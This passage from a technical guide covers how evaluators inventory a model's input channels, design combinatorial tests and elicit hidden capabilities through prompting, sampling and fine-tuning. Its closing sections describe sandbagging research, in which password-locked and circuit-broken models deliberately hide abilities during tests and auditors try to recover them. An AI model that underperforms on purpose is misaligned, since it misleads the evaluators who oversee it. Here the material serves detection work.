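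Two other model families showed the same pattern on mixed operations. The pattern also appeared in a small test of calling software tools, where training on one call at a time didn't prepare the model for requests that needed several. Even models trained on sequences did badly on long branching tasks, and that training helped only modestly when a task required a new skill.

Part of the explanation is multiplication again. If each step has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, a 30-step task fails 26% of the time. He and colleagues give a more general bound on the probability of failure:

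Pr[failure] ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps in training, and C measures how poorly those steps cover the situations that arise during the whole task. With the best possible coverage, C equals the number of steps, so the bound for this example is 30%. If the typical situation in the whole task is ten times rarer in training, C rises to 300 and the bound guarantees nothing. Some situations, such as having two branches ready to continue at once, never occur in single-step training, so even a perfect score there places no limit on failures in the whole task.

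*OMEGA* (2025) reports similar results on its set of mathematics problems. Models trained by RL on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that required both. The few successes involved closely related skills that training had reinforced well.

Models do much better on untrained combinations if their training includes some other combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems made by joining two others were tested on problems made by joining three. A model with four billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. A model with 30 billion reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. An evaluator who finds two-part problems in a training recipe should therefore expect some success on three-part ones.

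Studies disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills if it has never seen a combination before. *Select and Improve* (2026) used RL to train models on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. RL greatly improved their results if earlier training on worked examples had included two-part problems, but brought no improvement if it had included only single problems, even though the models had all the separate skills. The paper notes a tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

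How often a model succeeds before RL begins may explain the difference. A model that gets each of five parts right 20% of the time would complete the whole chain about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. On easier combinations, it would succeed often enough to improve. Neither result shows whether this is the reason, and a forecaster who knows only that a developer used RL can't tell which case applies.

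RL seems better than imitation at generalizing to new combinations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that RL beat training on worked answers when the test contained unseen combinations. Models trained on worked answers tended to overfit the combinations they saw most often. He et al. found a similar gap on long problems.

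The difficulty of a combination depends on its structure as well as its number of parts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training, as well as new arrangements of operations. But they learned arrangements that divide the work evenly before deep, lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

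### Inputs that developers train separately

Developers can also add new conditioning channels to a finished model, one at a time. If channels trained separately work together, each new channel adds untrained combinations with every earlier channel.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, added channels by inventing words. Each word stands for a skill and consists of 20 vectors, which are trained while the rest of the model stays frozen. They first taught a small language model operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding one to each. They then trained one invented word for shifting the digits and another for marking which were even.

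Both invented words worked in combination with a familiar operation that their training had left out. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the model's weights, matched them on trained combinations but did worst on untrained ones. The two words also worked together, although each was trained without the other. They clearly outperformed prompts containing up to 200 examples.

Success depended heavily on how varied the training was. The researchers kept the number of examples at 100,000 and changed only how many operations an example could contain:

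| Most operations in a training example | Marking even digits, with an untrained partner | Shifting digits, with an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 46% |
| 2 | 60% | 72% |
| 3 | 85% | 72% |

Results varied widely between partners around the 36% average, with a standard deviation of 44 points. Longer words didn't always help. Beyond 20 vectors, accuracy on untrained combinations fell while accuracy on trained ones stayed almost perfect, so testing only trained combinations would have missed the drop.

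Berthon and colleagues then taught a three-billion-parameter model two forms of argument in ordinary language, each with its own invented word. Given both words, the model could write short texts that contained both forms, though it hadn't been trained to combine them. The test had only 50 requests, and another language model graded the answers. The models were also small and their skills clearly defined, so the results don't show that invented words would combine as well in a large model with vaguer skills.

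The size or quality of the main model may determine whether extra inputs help. In *AI Mindmeld*, Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026) used connectors to link language models to specialist models of proteins and small molecules. Each connector converts a specialist's internal description of a protein or molecule into signals and writes them into the language model at one position in the prompt. They trained each connector separately and kept the language model and the specialist frozen.

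They then gave each language model three descriptions of the same protein, from three specialists, and asked yes-or-no questions about it. No connector had trained alongside another. This is how the combination compared with using one connector at a time:

| Language model | Kinds of question used in training | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Worse than every single connector | Worse than every single connector |
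| Gemma 3 12B | Close to the best single connector | Worse than every single connector |
| Kimi K2.6 | Better than every single connector | Better than every single connector |

In Kimi K2.6, combining these inputs brings out more than any one input does, but an evaluator who tested only Gemma 3 4B would conclude that combining them does harm. Kimi is much larger, with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. But it also comes from a different developer and had different training, so, as Golkar and colleagues point out, the comparison can't show that size is the cause.

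In a harder test, the models had to judge whether a given protein takes part in a reaction with a given molecule, which requires relating the two inputs. The score was how often a model ranked a true pair above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemma 3 4B was near that level. Kimi reached only 0.57 with unfamiliar molecules and 0.59 with familiar ones. With larger specialists and more elaborate connectors, it reached 0.75 and 0.80, so the weak first result understated what the combination could do.

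Asking the models to reason before answering made all three worse at questions about proteins. They often treated the inserted signal as a protein's name, and may then have reasoned from the name and ignored the rest of the information. The reasoning was limited to 200 tokens, so longer reasoning might give different results.

### What the training recipe can predict

The variety of tasks in training is one of the more useful things for a forecaster to check. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate a computer with a mouse. Their artificial training data covered 20 detailed types of task, such as selecting text or dragging a shape. The model succeeded at least once on 27 of the 33 types in a test, so at least seven of those 27 were missing from the artificial data. The researchers suggest, for example, that a model that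 has learned to handle text and picture regions separately may be able to select text inside a picture.

Adding new kinds of task also improved performance on other kinds, but adding more examples of one kind brought no lasting improvement. The count of 27 is lenient because a type needed only one success in about six test examples. The model also trained on an outside dataset, which may have contained some of the tasks counted as new.

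It is reasonable to predict that a model with varied training will manage some untrained combinations, but predictions about any particular combination deserve much less confidence. Zhang and colleagues report that learning to click on filled spreadsheet cells doesn't teach a model to click on blank ones. To a person, these look like the same task, while selecting text in a photograph looks more different.

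The recipe can also reveal properties that always appear together. Okawa and colleagues trained a model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. The data included both sizes, colors and shapes, but the only small shapes were triangles. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on some of the missing combinations didn't fix this, and in some cases it made the model forget what it had learned. Including every property in training isn't enough if the data gives the model no way to separate one from another.

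In the same study, the model started learning to change colour after about ten pictures of large blue circles, but learning to change shape required more examples. The researchers suggest that developers could prevent a harmful ability by keeping the number of relevant examples below the threshold at which a model starts to learn it, without removing every one. But nobody knows the threshold for a real ability in advance, and it may differ between models, so developers who used this method would still have to test for the ability.

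*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that language models acquired abilities abruptly, at times that depended on the random numbers training started from. Each ability appeared together with an attention pattern, a way of picking out relevant earlier parts of the text. Copying the pattern into an earlier version of the model brought out the ability sooner. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and in more of the runs. Forecasters can therefore expect a given ability to be more likely in a larger model, but even with the complete training recipe, they may not be able to tell whether a particular model has it.

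In the circle experiment, the usual training measurements, loss (how well the model fits its training data) and the accuracy curve, didn't show when the model became able to vary colour and size separately. The recipe also doesn't identify which input will work. Whisper's shared encoder space made translation out of English plausible, but someone still had to discover that the transcription marker worked and the translation marker didn't.

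Later training can again change what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues gave their trained model extra training on clicking in common software. Its scores rose from 26.3% to 41.5% on one established test of clicking and from 15.8% to 29.7% on another. On their own broader test, which includes dragging and drawing, its score fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. A forecast based on how the original model was trained would have overestimated how well the final model handled this broader range of actions, and the higher scores on the standard tests would have made the error harder to notice.

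## How to list a model's channels and choose which combinations to test

An evaluator can't tell from the training recipe which input will bring out an ability, so they have to try combinations. Even a simple model usually has too many combinations to test them all. The five steps below produce a list of tests short enough to run.

### Step 1: List every channel

The inventory should cover everything that reaches the model, including inputs that the product hides, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and sampling settings.

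OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two downloadable models that take only text. The card describes at least five channels, although a feature list might suggest only one. Anyone who runs the models also controls sampling and the weights.

| Channel | Settings | Who can usually reach such a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Message role | System, developer, user, assistant or tool | Chat users write only user messages; customers of a programming interface can write most of the others |
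| Reasoning level | Low, medium or high, set by a keyword in the system message | Programming customers, and chat users if the product has a menu for it |
| Tools | Web browsing, Python, and any function a developer describes | Programming customers |
| Message section | Private reasoning, tool calls or the final answer | The provider |
| Special tokens | Markers for the start, end and author of each message | Anyone with the weights |
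| Sampling | How randomly the model picks tokens, and which ones it may pick | Programming customers, within limits |
| Weights | Any further training | Anyone with the file, and customers of a fine-tuning service |

A message's role is a channel because the models prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. The same sentence can have a different effect depending on its role.

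These settings can change results greatly. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model scored 50.4% at low reasoning without tools and 97.9% at high reasoning with them. The settings also affect each other. In competitive programming, access to tools lowered the smaller model's rating from 1366 to 1251 at low reasoning but raised it from 2230 to 2516 at high reasoning. Someone who tested tools only at low reasoning would have concluded that they hurt performance. The highest reasoning level is not always best, either. On a customer-service test for an airline, the smaller model scored 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high.

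Hidden channels often turn up in technical files. Documentation of Whisper's tokenizer, hosted by Mintlify, lists a start-of-language-model token that Radford and colleagues omit from their description of the prompt format. The token may never have appeared in training, but a tester can still put it in a prompt. Instructions to developers are also useful. OpenAI's card advises them to remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so leaving it in is another combination that anyone with the weights can try.

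If a tester knows about a channel but can't reach it, it should stay on the list, marked as untested.

### Step 2: Mark the trained and documented combinations

Each combination needs one label for whether it appeared in training (yes, no or unknown) and another for whether the developer documents it. Whisper's published format makes the first label fairly easy to assign. The recording can be in any of 99 languages, the language marker can name any of them, and there are two task markers. This gives 99 × 99 × 2 = 19,602 combinations, or twice as many with the timestamp setting.

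| Task marker | Language of recording and language marker | Combinations | Part of the stated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | Same | 99 | Yes |
| Transcribe | Different | 9,702 | No |
| Translate | Same, but not English | 98 | Yes |
| Translate | Both English | 1 | No |
| Translate | Different | 9,702 | No |

Only 197 combinations, or 1%, match the stated training tasks. The figure is approximate because Radford and colleagues mention 99 language markers but describe the non-English transcription data as covering 96 languages. At least one "no" is wrong in practice, because Whisper's mislabelled Welsh data paired English speech with the Welsh and translation markers, a combination that belongs in the last row.

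An evaluator could easily miss the gap by treating the recording's language and the language marker as one channel, since they normally match. The grid would then have only 99 × 2 = 198 combinations, and training covered all but one of them. This grid would leave out Whisper's translation into German, which requires English speech with a German marker.

Documentation describes what a developer intended, and readers sometimes mistake this for a tested limit. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) states that Whisper "can only perform any-to-English translation". This is correct as a description of the training tasks, but Peng and colleagues got Whisper to translate into German, Russian and French the same year.

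### Step 3: Reduce the number of tests

The first way to reduce the number of combinations is to group similar settings. An evaluator could choose nine languages that differ in script, family and amount of training data, which would cut Whisper's grid to 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 combinations, few enough to test in full. One language may not represent its group, so any surprising result is a reason to test a second language from the same group.

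If the grid is still too large, software testing offers a method called *pairwise testing*. Its aim is to try every pair of settings at least once without trying every full combination. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the example of three on-off switches. There are eight ways to set them, but four tests include every pair:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
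|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

A pairwise *covering array* is a table of tests that includes all four joint settings of every pair of switches. More generally, a t-way covering array includes all joint settings of every group of t channels (pairwise is t = 2). The reduction in tests grows with the number of channels. For ten switches, 13 tests include every three-way combination, compared with 1,024 tests for the full grid.

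With n channels of v settings each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ log n

The number of tests therefore grows slowly as channels are added but quickly as each channel gets more settings. NIST, the US standards institute that published the guide, recommends fewer than about ten settings per channel.

Channels often have different numbers of settings. Take an invented model with five input formats, four tasks, three reasoning levels, three kinds of system message, and tools that are on or off. It has 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 combinations. Every pairwise design needs at least 20 tests, because there are 20 pairs of format and task and one test can include only one of them. Here, 20 are also enough. Each cell below is one test and gives the reasoning level, the system message and the tool setting:

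| | Answer | Summarise | Translate | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | low, none, off | medium, custom, on | high, default, off | low, none, on |
| Photograph | medium, default, on | high, none, off | low, custom, on | medium, default, off |
| Scanned page | high, custom, off | low, default, on | medium, none, off | high, custom, on |
| Speech | low, none, on | medium, custom, off | high, default, on | low, none, off |
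| Video | medium, default, off | high, none, on | low, custom, off | medium, default, on |

These tests include all 113 pairs of settings but only a third of the 60 combinations of format, task and reasoning level. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 60 tests.

Test designs for larger models need software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several generators, including ACTS and PICT. ACTS, from NIST, can leave out impossible combinations and cover some channels more thoroughly than others.

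#### How many settings interact in software failures

Pairwise testing relies on the idea that few settings are needed to cause a failure. NIST began checking this in 1999. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei bring together results for six systems, given here as the cumulative percentage of failures that needed no more than a certain number of interacting variables:

| System | One variable | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most variables any failure needed |
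|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 5 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 5 |

No failure needed more than six variables to trigger it. Pairwise testing would have caught nearly all the medical device failures but only 53% of those in TCAS, where researchers had planted the errors. According to the guide, pairwise testing is therefore insufficient for critical software.

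The evidence has gaps. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) drew the NASA figures from 329 error reports. They note that only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the variables. They also warn that the method suits software whose variables have few possible values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A chat model, by contrast, accepts any text, and its answer can depend on the whole conversation.

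#### Whether the pattern holds for neural networks

Nobody has shown that the abilities of generative models follow this pattern. Earlier work applied combinatorial testing to other parts of the problem. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) gives examples involving combinations of neurons, labels in an image, or regions of a model's internal space.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung et al., 2026) offers partial support. It measured the accuracy of five image and text classifiers under one or two input alterations at a time, such as blur or typing errors, and used the results to predict accuracy under three or four. The predictions for whole regions of the test space had an error of less than 7%. However, the models were small, and the method predicts average accuracy, which can look fine even when a rare combination behaves very differently.

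Rare combinations mattered in *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which gave four models questions about pictures and damaged both the pictures and the wording in 400 combined ways. On questions that Alibaba's two Qwen models had passed under every type of damage separately, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, but 26–29% of those questions failed under at least one combination.

Because Wan and Wang ran the full grid, they could check how many of the affected questions a shorter test would have found. These are the results for the two Qwen models with 25 tests per question:

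| How the 25 tests were chosen | Affected questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65–68% |
| Order learned from other models | about 80% |

The covering array beat random choice but missed almost half of the affected questions, and a simple rule did better. The study measured failures, so the percentages may not carry over to a search for hidden abilities. The result is still a good reason to treat a pairwise design as a first sweep.

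A bug that needs two settings will usually appear in any test that includes both, but an ability that needs two settings can stay hidden if a third is wrong. For example, a pairwise design for Whisper would include English speech with the German marker, but perhaps only with the translation marker, which makes the model output English. The evaluator would then record a failure for that pair, even though it works well with the transcription marker.

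It therefore makes sense to cover three-way combinations of the channels most likely to block each other, such as task, format and language, and only pairs of the rest. If the budget doesn't allow this, the evaluator can rerun the most important failed tests with one other channel changed.

### Step 4: Rank the remaining combinations

After the 20 tests, the invented model still has 340 untested combinations. Three criteria help to order them.

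First, a combination deserves more attention if the model is already good at each part, since it has to get every part right at once. This is only a guide, because the model may be good at something the evaluator hasn't measured. For example, Whisper's transcripts of Kabuverdianu were poor, but its English translations were useful.

The second criterion is who can reach the channels, since the European code calls for tests to match what likely misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples of what to vary, including tools, fine-tuning, prompts, rate limits and the amount of computation per answer. A combination open to every chat user should usually be tested before one that requires access to the developer's servers, unless the developer plans to publish the weights.

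The third criterion is the harm the output could do. OpenAI applied the last two criteria to gpt-oss. It expected attackers to retrain the published weights, so it fine-tuned the larger model for misuse in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks, two of its three main risk categories. The retrained versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in both.

Suppose an evaluator is looking for help with cyberattacks in the invented model, which its developer offers through a programming interface without releasing the weights:

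| Combination | Strength of parts | Who can reach it | Possible harm | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a computer screen, "continue", tools on | Strong | Any programming customer | Severe: the model might carry on an intrusion shown in the video | 1 |
| The same, after retraining the weights | Strong | Staff, or someone who steals the weights | Severe | 2 |
| Speech, "translate", tools off | Strong | Every user | Slight | 3 |

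Multiplying scores for the three criteria would make the ranking look more exact than it is. A severe possible harm can justify a test even if the parts are weak, particularly if the test takes little effort.

Results from earlier models can help evaluators decide which combinations to test first. With only ten tests per question, the order Wan and Wang learned from other models found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for an order that put the strongest damage first. But collecting those results from scratch would have taken at least 327,000 model calls, while testing a new model on 300 questions took 10,000 to 13,000. The method therefore mainly helps evaluators who already have records of earlier tests, so it is worth recording every combination tested, including the failures.

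### Step 5: Leave time for open-ended exploration

A grid contains only the channels and settings that someone thought to list. Peng and colleagues demonstrated three new uses of Whisper, but only one of them, translation out of English, appears among the 19,602 combinations. Of the other two, one puts two language markers in a slot meant for one, and the other puts a list of objects in a slot meant for a transcript.

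Even a larger grid couldn't cover every combination, because the transcript slot accepts any text. Allowing two different language markers, in either order, would add about 1.9 million combinations. Both orders need testing, since Peng and colleagues tried both and had the best results with Mandarin first.

Earlier discoveries suggest some things to try:

- Put the wrong kind of content in a slot.
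- Fill a slot twice, or blend two settings. Google's translator produced Ukrainian from a blend of the Russian and Belarusian tokens.
- Present the task as a familiar type of document, as people did with chess notation.
- Leave in something the developer says to remove, such as gpt-oss's old reasoning.
- Read the outputs that counted as failures, which is how Peng and colleagues first noticed Whisper translating into Mandarin.

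An example safety framework from METR (2025), based partly on the European code, includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour. Another version has separate headings for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and integrating the findings. If the evaluator finds a new setting, they should add it to the inventory and go back to step 2, because it creates new combinations with every other channel.

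There is no established figure for how much time to set aside. In a one-week evaluation, a day would be reasonable, preferably early enough to leave time to follow up on anything the testers find.

### Common mistakes

Many mistakes at this stage show up in the test plan or the results. The easiest safeguard is to include a few trained combinations in every run. The model should do well on these, so a poor result suggests a mistake.

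| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Listing only the inputs the product displays | The inventory matches the user guide and has no entry for the system message or sampling |
| Merging two channels that normally match | Almost every combination in the grid counts as trained |
| Using a broken prompt or a weak setting throughout | The trained combinations also fail, or score far below the developer's published results |
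| Testing only the most extreme settings | A milder setting gives a different result. In Wan and Wang's study, 11–14% of the Qwen questions that survived all the strongest combinations failed under another one |
| Treating full pairwise coverage as full coverage | The results give the percentage of pairs tested but not the number of three-way combinations left out |
| Grading only for the expected output | The records contain scores but no description of what the model produced instead |
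| Skipping exploration | Every finding uses a channel from the original list |

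## How to elicit a capability through a chosen combination

Elicitation usually starts with cheap changes to the prompt and moves on to repeated sampling and retraining if those fail. Take the invented model that learned to summarise speech and to translate typed text into French, but never to translate speech. An evaluator who wants to know whether it can translate a recording could work in this order:

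| Step | For spoken translation | Main cost | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use documented prompts | Translate typed text and summarise a recording | A few dozen runs | Probably a faulty setup, since the model trained on both tasks |
| 2. Change one channel | Keep the translation prompt but supply a recording | One set of runs per change | That change isn't enough by itself |
| 3. Change channels together | Also vary the system message and reasoning level | Multiplies with every channel | Those settings don't work, though others might |
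| 4. Constrain the output | Allow only French words | Little computing, but needs control over sampling | If the French is wrong, the choice of language wasn't the only obstacle |
| 5. Repeat the attempt | Try the same recordings dozens of times | Rises with the number and length of attempts | The success rate is probably below a limit that the evaluator can calculate |
| 6. Fine-tune on a few examples | Train on several recordings with French translations | Writing the examples, and access to training | The best evidence that the ability is missing, though not proof |

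The later steps are worth taking even after an early step succeeds if the evaluator needs to know how reliable the ability could become.

### Separate tasks for trying and testing

Trying many settings makes the top-scoring one look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 25 tasks. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 65% on average. On new tasks, it would average 50%.

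METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines divide the tasks into a development set for trying out methods and a test set for measuring the final result. If the score is much higher on the development set, the evaluator has probably tuned the method too closely to those tasks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives compatible advice in its July 2025 protocol. It tells researchers to establish a baseline, run a small pilot study and make sure no test answers leak into the examples. Its teams also report failed methods so that colleagues don't repeat them.

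### From the documented prompt to a new combination

If the hypothetical model can't summarise a recording, the audio may be reaching it in the wrong format, so a failure to translate speech wouldn't show that it lacks that capability.

In the earlier example with 360 combinations, changing one channel at a time takes only 12 runs per task, plus the baseline. It also shows which change made the difference.

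However, the result depends on which documented prompt you start from. Someone who kept Whisper's translation marker and varied everything else would have missed that it can translate into German, so starting from two or three documented prompts is safer.

Some abilities need two changes at once. The evaluator can measure how much two changes, A and B, add to each other by testing all four settings on the same tasks:

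I = S(A and B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither)

Here S is the success rate. If the model succeeds 4% of the time with neither change, 6% with A, 5% with B and 40% with both, then I is 40 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 33 percentage points. Testing the changes separately would not have revealed this effect. But the formula combines the random errors of four measurements, so with 25 tasks per setting and success rates near 50%, chance alone can easily produce an apparent effect of 20 points.

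### Wording the request

The wording of a text instruction can matter as much as the choice of channels. Wiedemer and colleagues measured this with a symmetry task. The first frame showed a grid with a coloured pattern on the left half, and Veo 3 had to mirror it on the right. An attempt counted only if every cell was correct. They tried ten prompts on 25 familiar shapes, such as letters and hearts, and 25 random patterns. These are the success rates for seven of them, judged by the best frame of a single attempt:

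| What the prompt asked for | Shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reflect the pattern along the central, vertical axis, leaving the existing part unchanged | 48% | 68% |
| The same, with a static camera | 42% | 65% |
| Reflect the pattern along the central, vertical axis | 28% | 40% |
| Fill in the right half cell by cell to make it symmetrical | 32% | 12% |
| Act as a "master symmetry solver" and mirror the left side | 24% | 8% |
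| Make a smooth, realistic animation that completes the pattern | 12% | 4% |
| Show a time-lapse of an artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

The best and worst prompts differ by 40 percentage points on shapes and 64 on random patterns. The 64-point comparison is slightly unfair, because the prompt that scored 4% never mentions symmetry. But the "master symmetry solver" prompt does mention it and still scored 60 points below the best. An evaluator who had tried only that prompt would have concluded that Veo 3 could hardly do the task.

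The test used too few patterns to show whether a prompt that scored 48% is better than one that scored 42%. The large differences are much harder to attribute to chance. Wiedemer and colleagues needed only 500 clips for the study.

Describing the goal precisely and stating what must not change can help elicit a capability. For image edits, asking for an instant change can avoid errors along the way. For mazes, asking for the solution step by step can help.

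Resemblance to the training data may matter too. Veo 3 scored higher on segmentation with a green background than with a white one, possibly because green screens are common in video. The first frame could also show the same task in different ways, with a maze drawn as a black-and-white grid, a Pac-Man game or the floor plan of a flat. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat all their scores as lower bounds, including those for tasks that Veo 3 failed.

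### Constraining the output

A model may have the right ability but still produce a more familiar kind of output. Peng and colleagues dealt with this in Whisper by limiting the tokens it could output. An evaluator of the invented model could similarly allow only common French tokens.

This takes almost no extra work if the evaluator controls sampling. Otherwise, the evaluator can throw away outputs in the wrong language and try again. If only one output in five is French, that takes five times as many attempts.

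The prompt for a video generator needs to state the task's constraints. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest asking for a glowing red dot once the goal is reached, so that the tester can find the finished solution without already knowing it. They also suggest giving Veo something harmless to move, such as a spinning colour wheel in a corner, so that it doesn't alter the solution.

A constraint can also supply part of the answer. Restricting a model to four multiple-choice options gives it a 25% chance of guessing correctly. In the translation test, the evaluator could replace the recordings with unrelated ones, keep the constraint, and score the output against the original translations. Any score the model still gets didn't come from understanding the original speech.

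Experimenters should also apply the same constraint to a trained combination, such as translating typed text. If the model then fails at that too, the constraint is damaging the output, and the failure with speech is not evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Repeating the attempt

Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The usual way to estimate pass@k is

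pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain only failures. With 12 attempts, 3 successes and k = 5, there are 792 possible groups of five, and 126 of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/792 = 0.84.

The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives 0.76 for the observed success rate of 25%. It is correct when p is the true rate, but its result is too low on average when p is estimated from a few attempts.

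The evaluator should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If a model solves half of the tasks on 50% of attempts and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 25%. Calculating pass@5 from that average gives 0.76, but the true value is 0.48 because extra attempts help with only half of the tasks.

A high pass@k is most worrying when the user can recognise a correct result. Someone can run ten programs to see which one works, but a person who speaks no French can't pick the best of ten French translations.

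#### When every attempt fails

If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures still allow at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 attempts, this is 22%. A task that Veo 3 failed 12 times out of 12 could therefore still be one that it solves more than a fifth of the time. The last column below assumes that the model's true rate is at the limit:

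| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance of at least one success in 20 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 12 | 22% | 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

These limits assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. They also apply only to the combination tested, so 299 failures with one prompt set no limit on the success rate with another.

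Giving every combination 299 attempts would be wasteful. AISI's open-source tool optstop stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

#### Giving each attempt enough time

An agent working on a multi-step task can also fail because it runs out of computing time. In March 2026, AISI published results suggesting that tests with modest limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. It has since run leading models with large budgets in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare, and found that tests with fixed budgets can systematically understate what agents can do, especially newer ones.

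The token budget also affects forecasts based on a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which its success rate drops below 50%. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the token limit meaningfully increased the estimated horizon. AISI notes that too low a budget risks an underestimate, while too high a budget wastes tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* adds that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, so using one limit for every task will underestimate performance most on the longest tasks.

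A sensible approach is to raise the budget on a few development tasks until the score levels off. The evaluator should count attempts that ran out of budget separately from those that finished with a wrong answer. If many ran out, the test hasn't yet shown much about the model's ability.

### Fine-tuning on a few examples

To find out which elicitation methods work, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without the password.

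The experiments used password-locked and circuit-broken models. A password-locked model learns to give poor answers when the password is missing. A circuit-broken model gets further training that also makes its internal representations different without the password. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same two designs, this extra training should make the hidden ability harder to recover.

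The tests covered multiple-choice questions and writing code:

| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Writing code, circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability in both kinds of model | Failed |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals) | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | Recovered the ability | Recovered the ability |

Combining methods also seemed to help. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning whenever possible, because prompting can work on one kind of task and fail on another. Steering failed even though similar adjustments had revealed hidden abilities in Park and colleagues' small image models. Prompting may have worked better on multiple-choice questions because the model had to get only one letter right, whereas a program needs many correct tokens.

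*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to elicit a capability, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted subject area. If the evaluator can judge answers but not write them, reinforcement learning often works too, though less reliably.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. Another team had to find those two without knowing how any of the models were made.

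Prompting misled the investigators. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some unrelated to the tasks, such as Bible verses. Many of these improved honest models as much as the sandbagging ones. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five models correctly.

Fine-tuning was much more effective at recovering performance. For each task, the team trained on one correct solution from a stronger model, repeated many times. One sandbagging model, Cedar, then performed better than it had with its password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time before training on those. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

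Examples from other tasks didn't help with Oak, although they did with Cedar, which underperformed much more widely. An evaluator of the invented model should therefore train on spoken translation itself, because training on written translation might not fix a failure with speech.

These results come from models that researchers deliberately made to fail. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be harder to elicit capabilities from models that underperform for other reasons.

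### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Fine-tuning can add new abilities, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had the ability before. Taylor and colleagues' results support this objection. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after training on one example. At tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

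Oak's result also calls for caution. Its password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 35, so training evidently did more than remove the deliberate underperformance. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation, which would tend to exaggerate the gains from training.

#### Measuring how much the model learned

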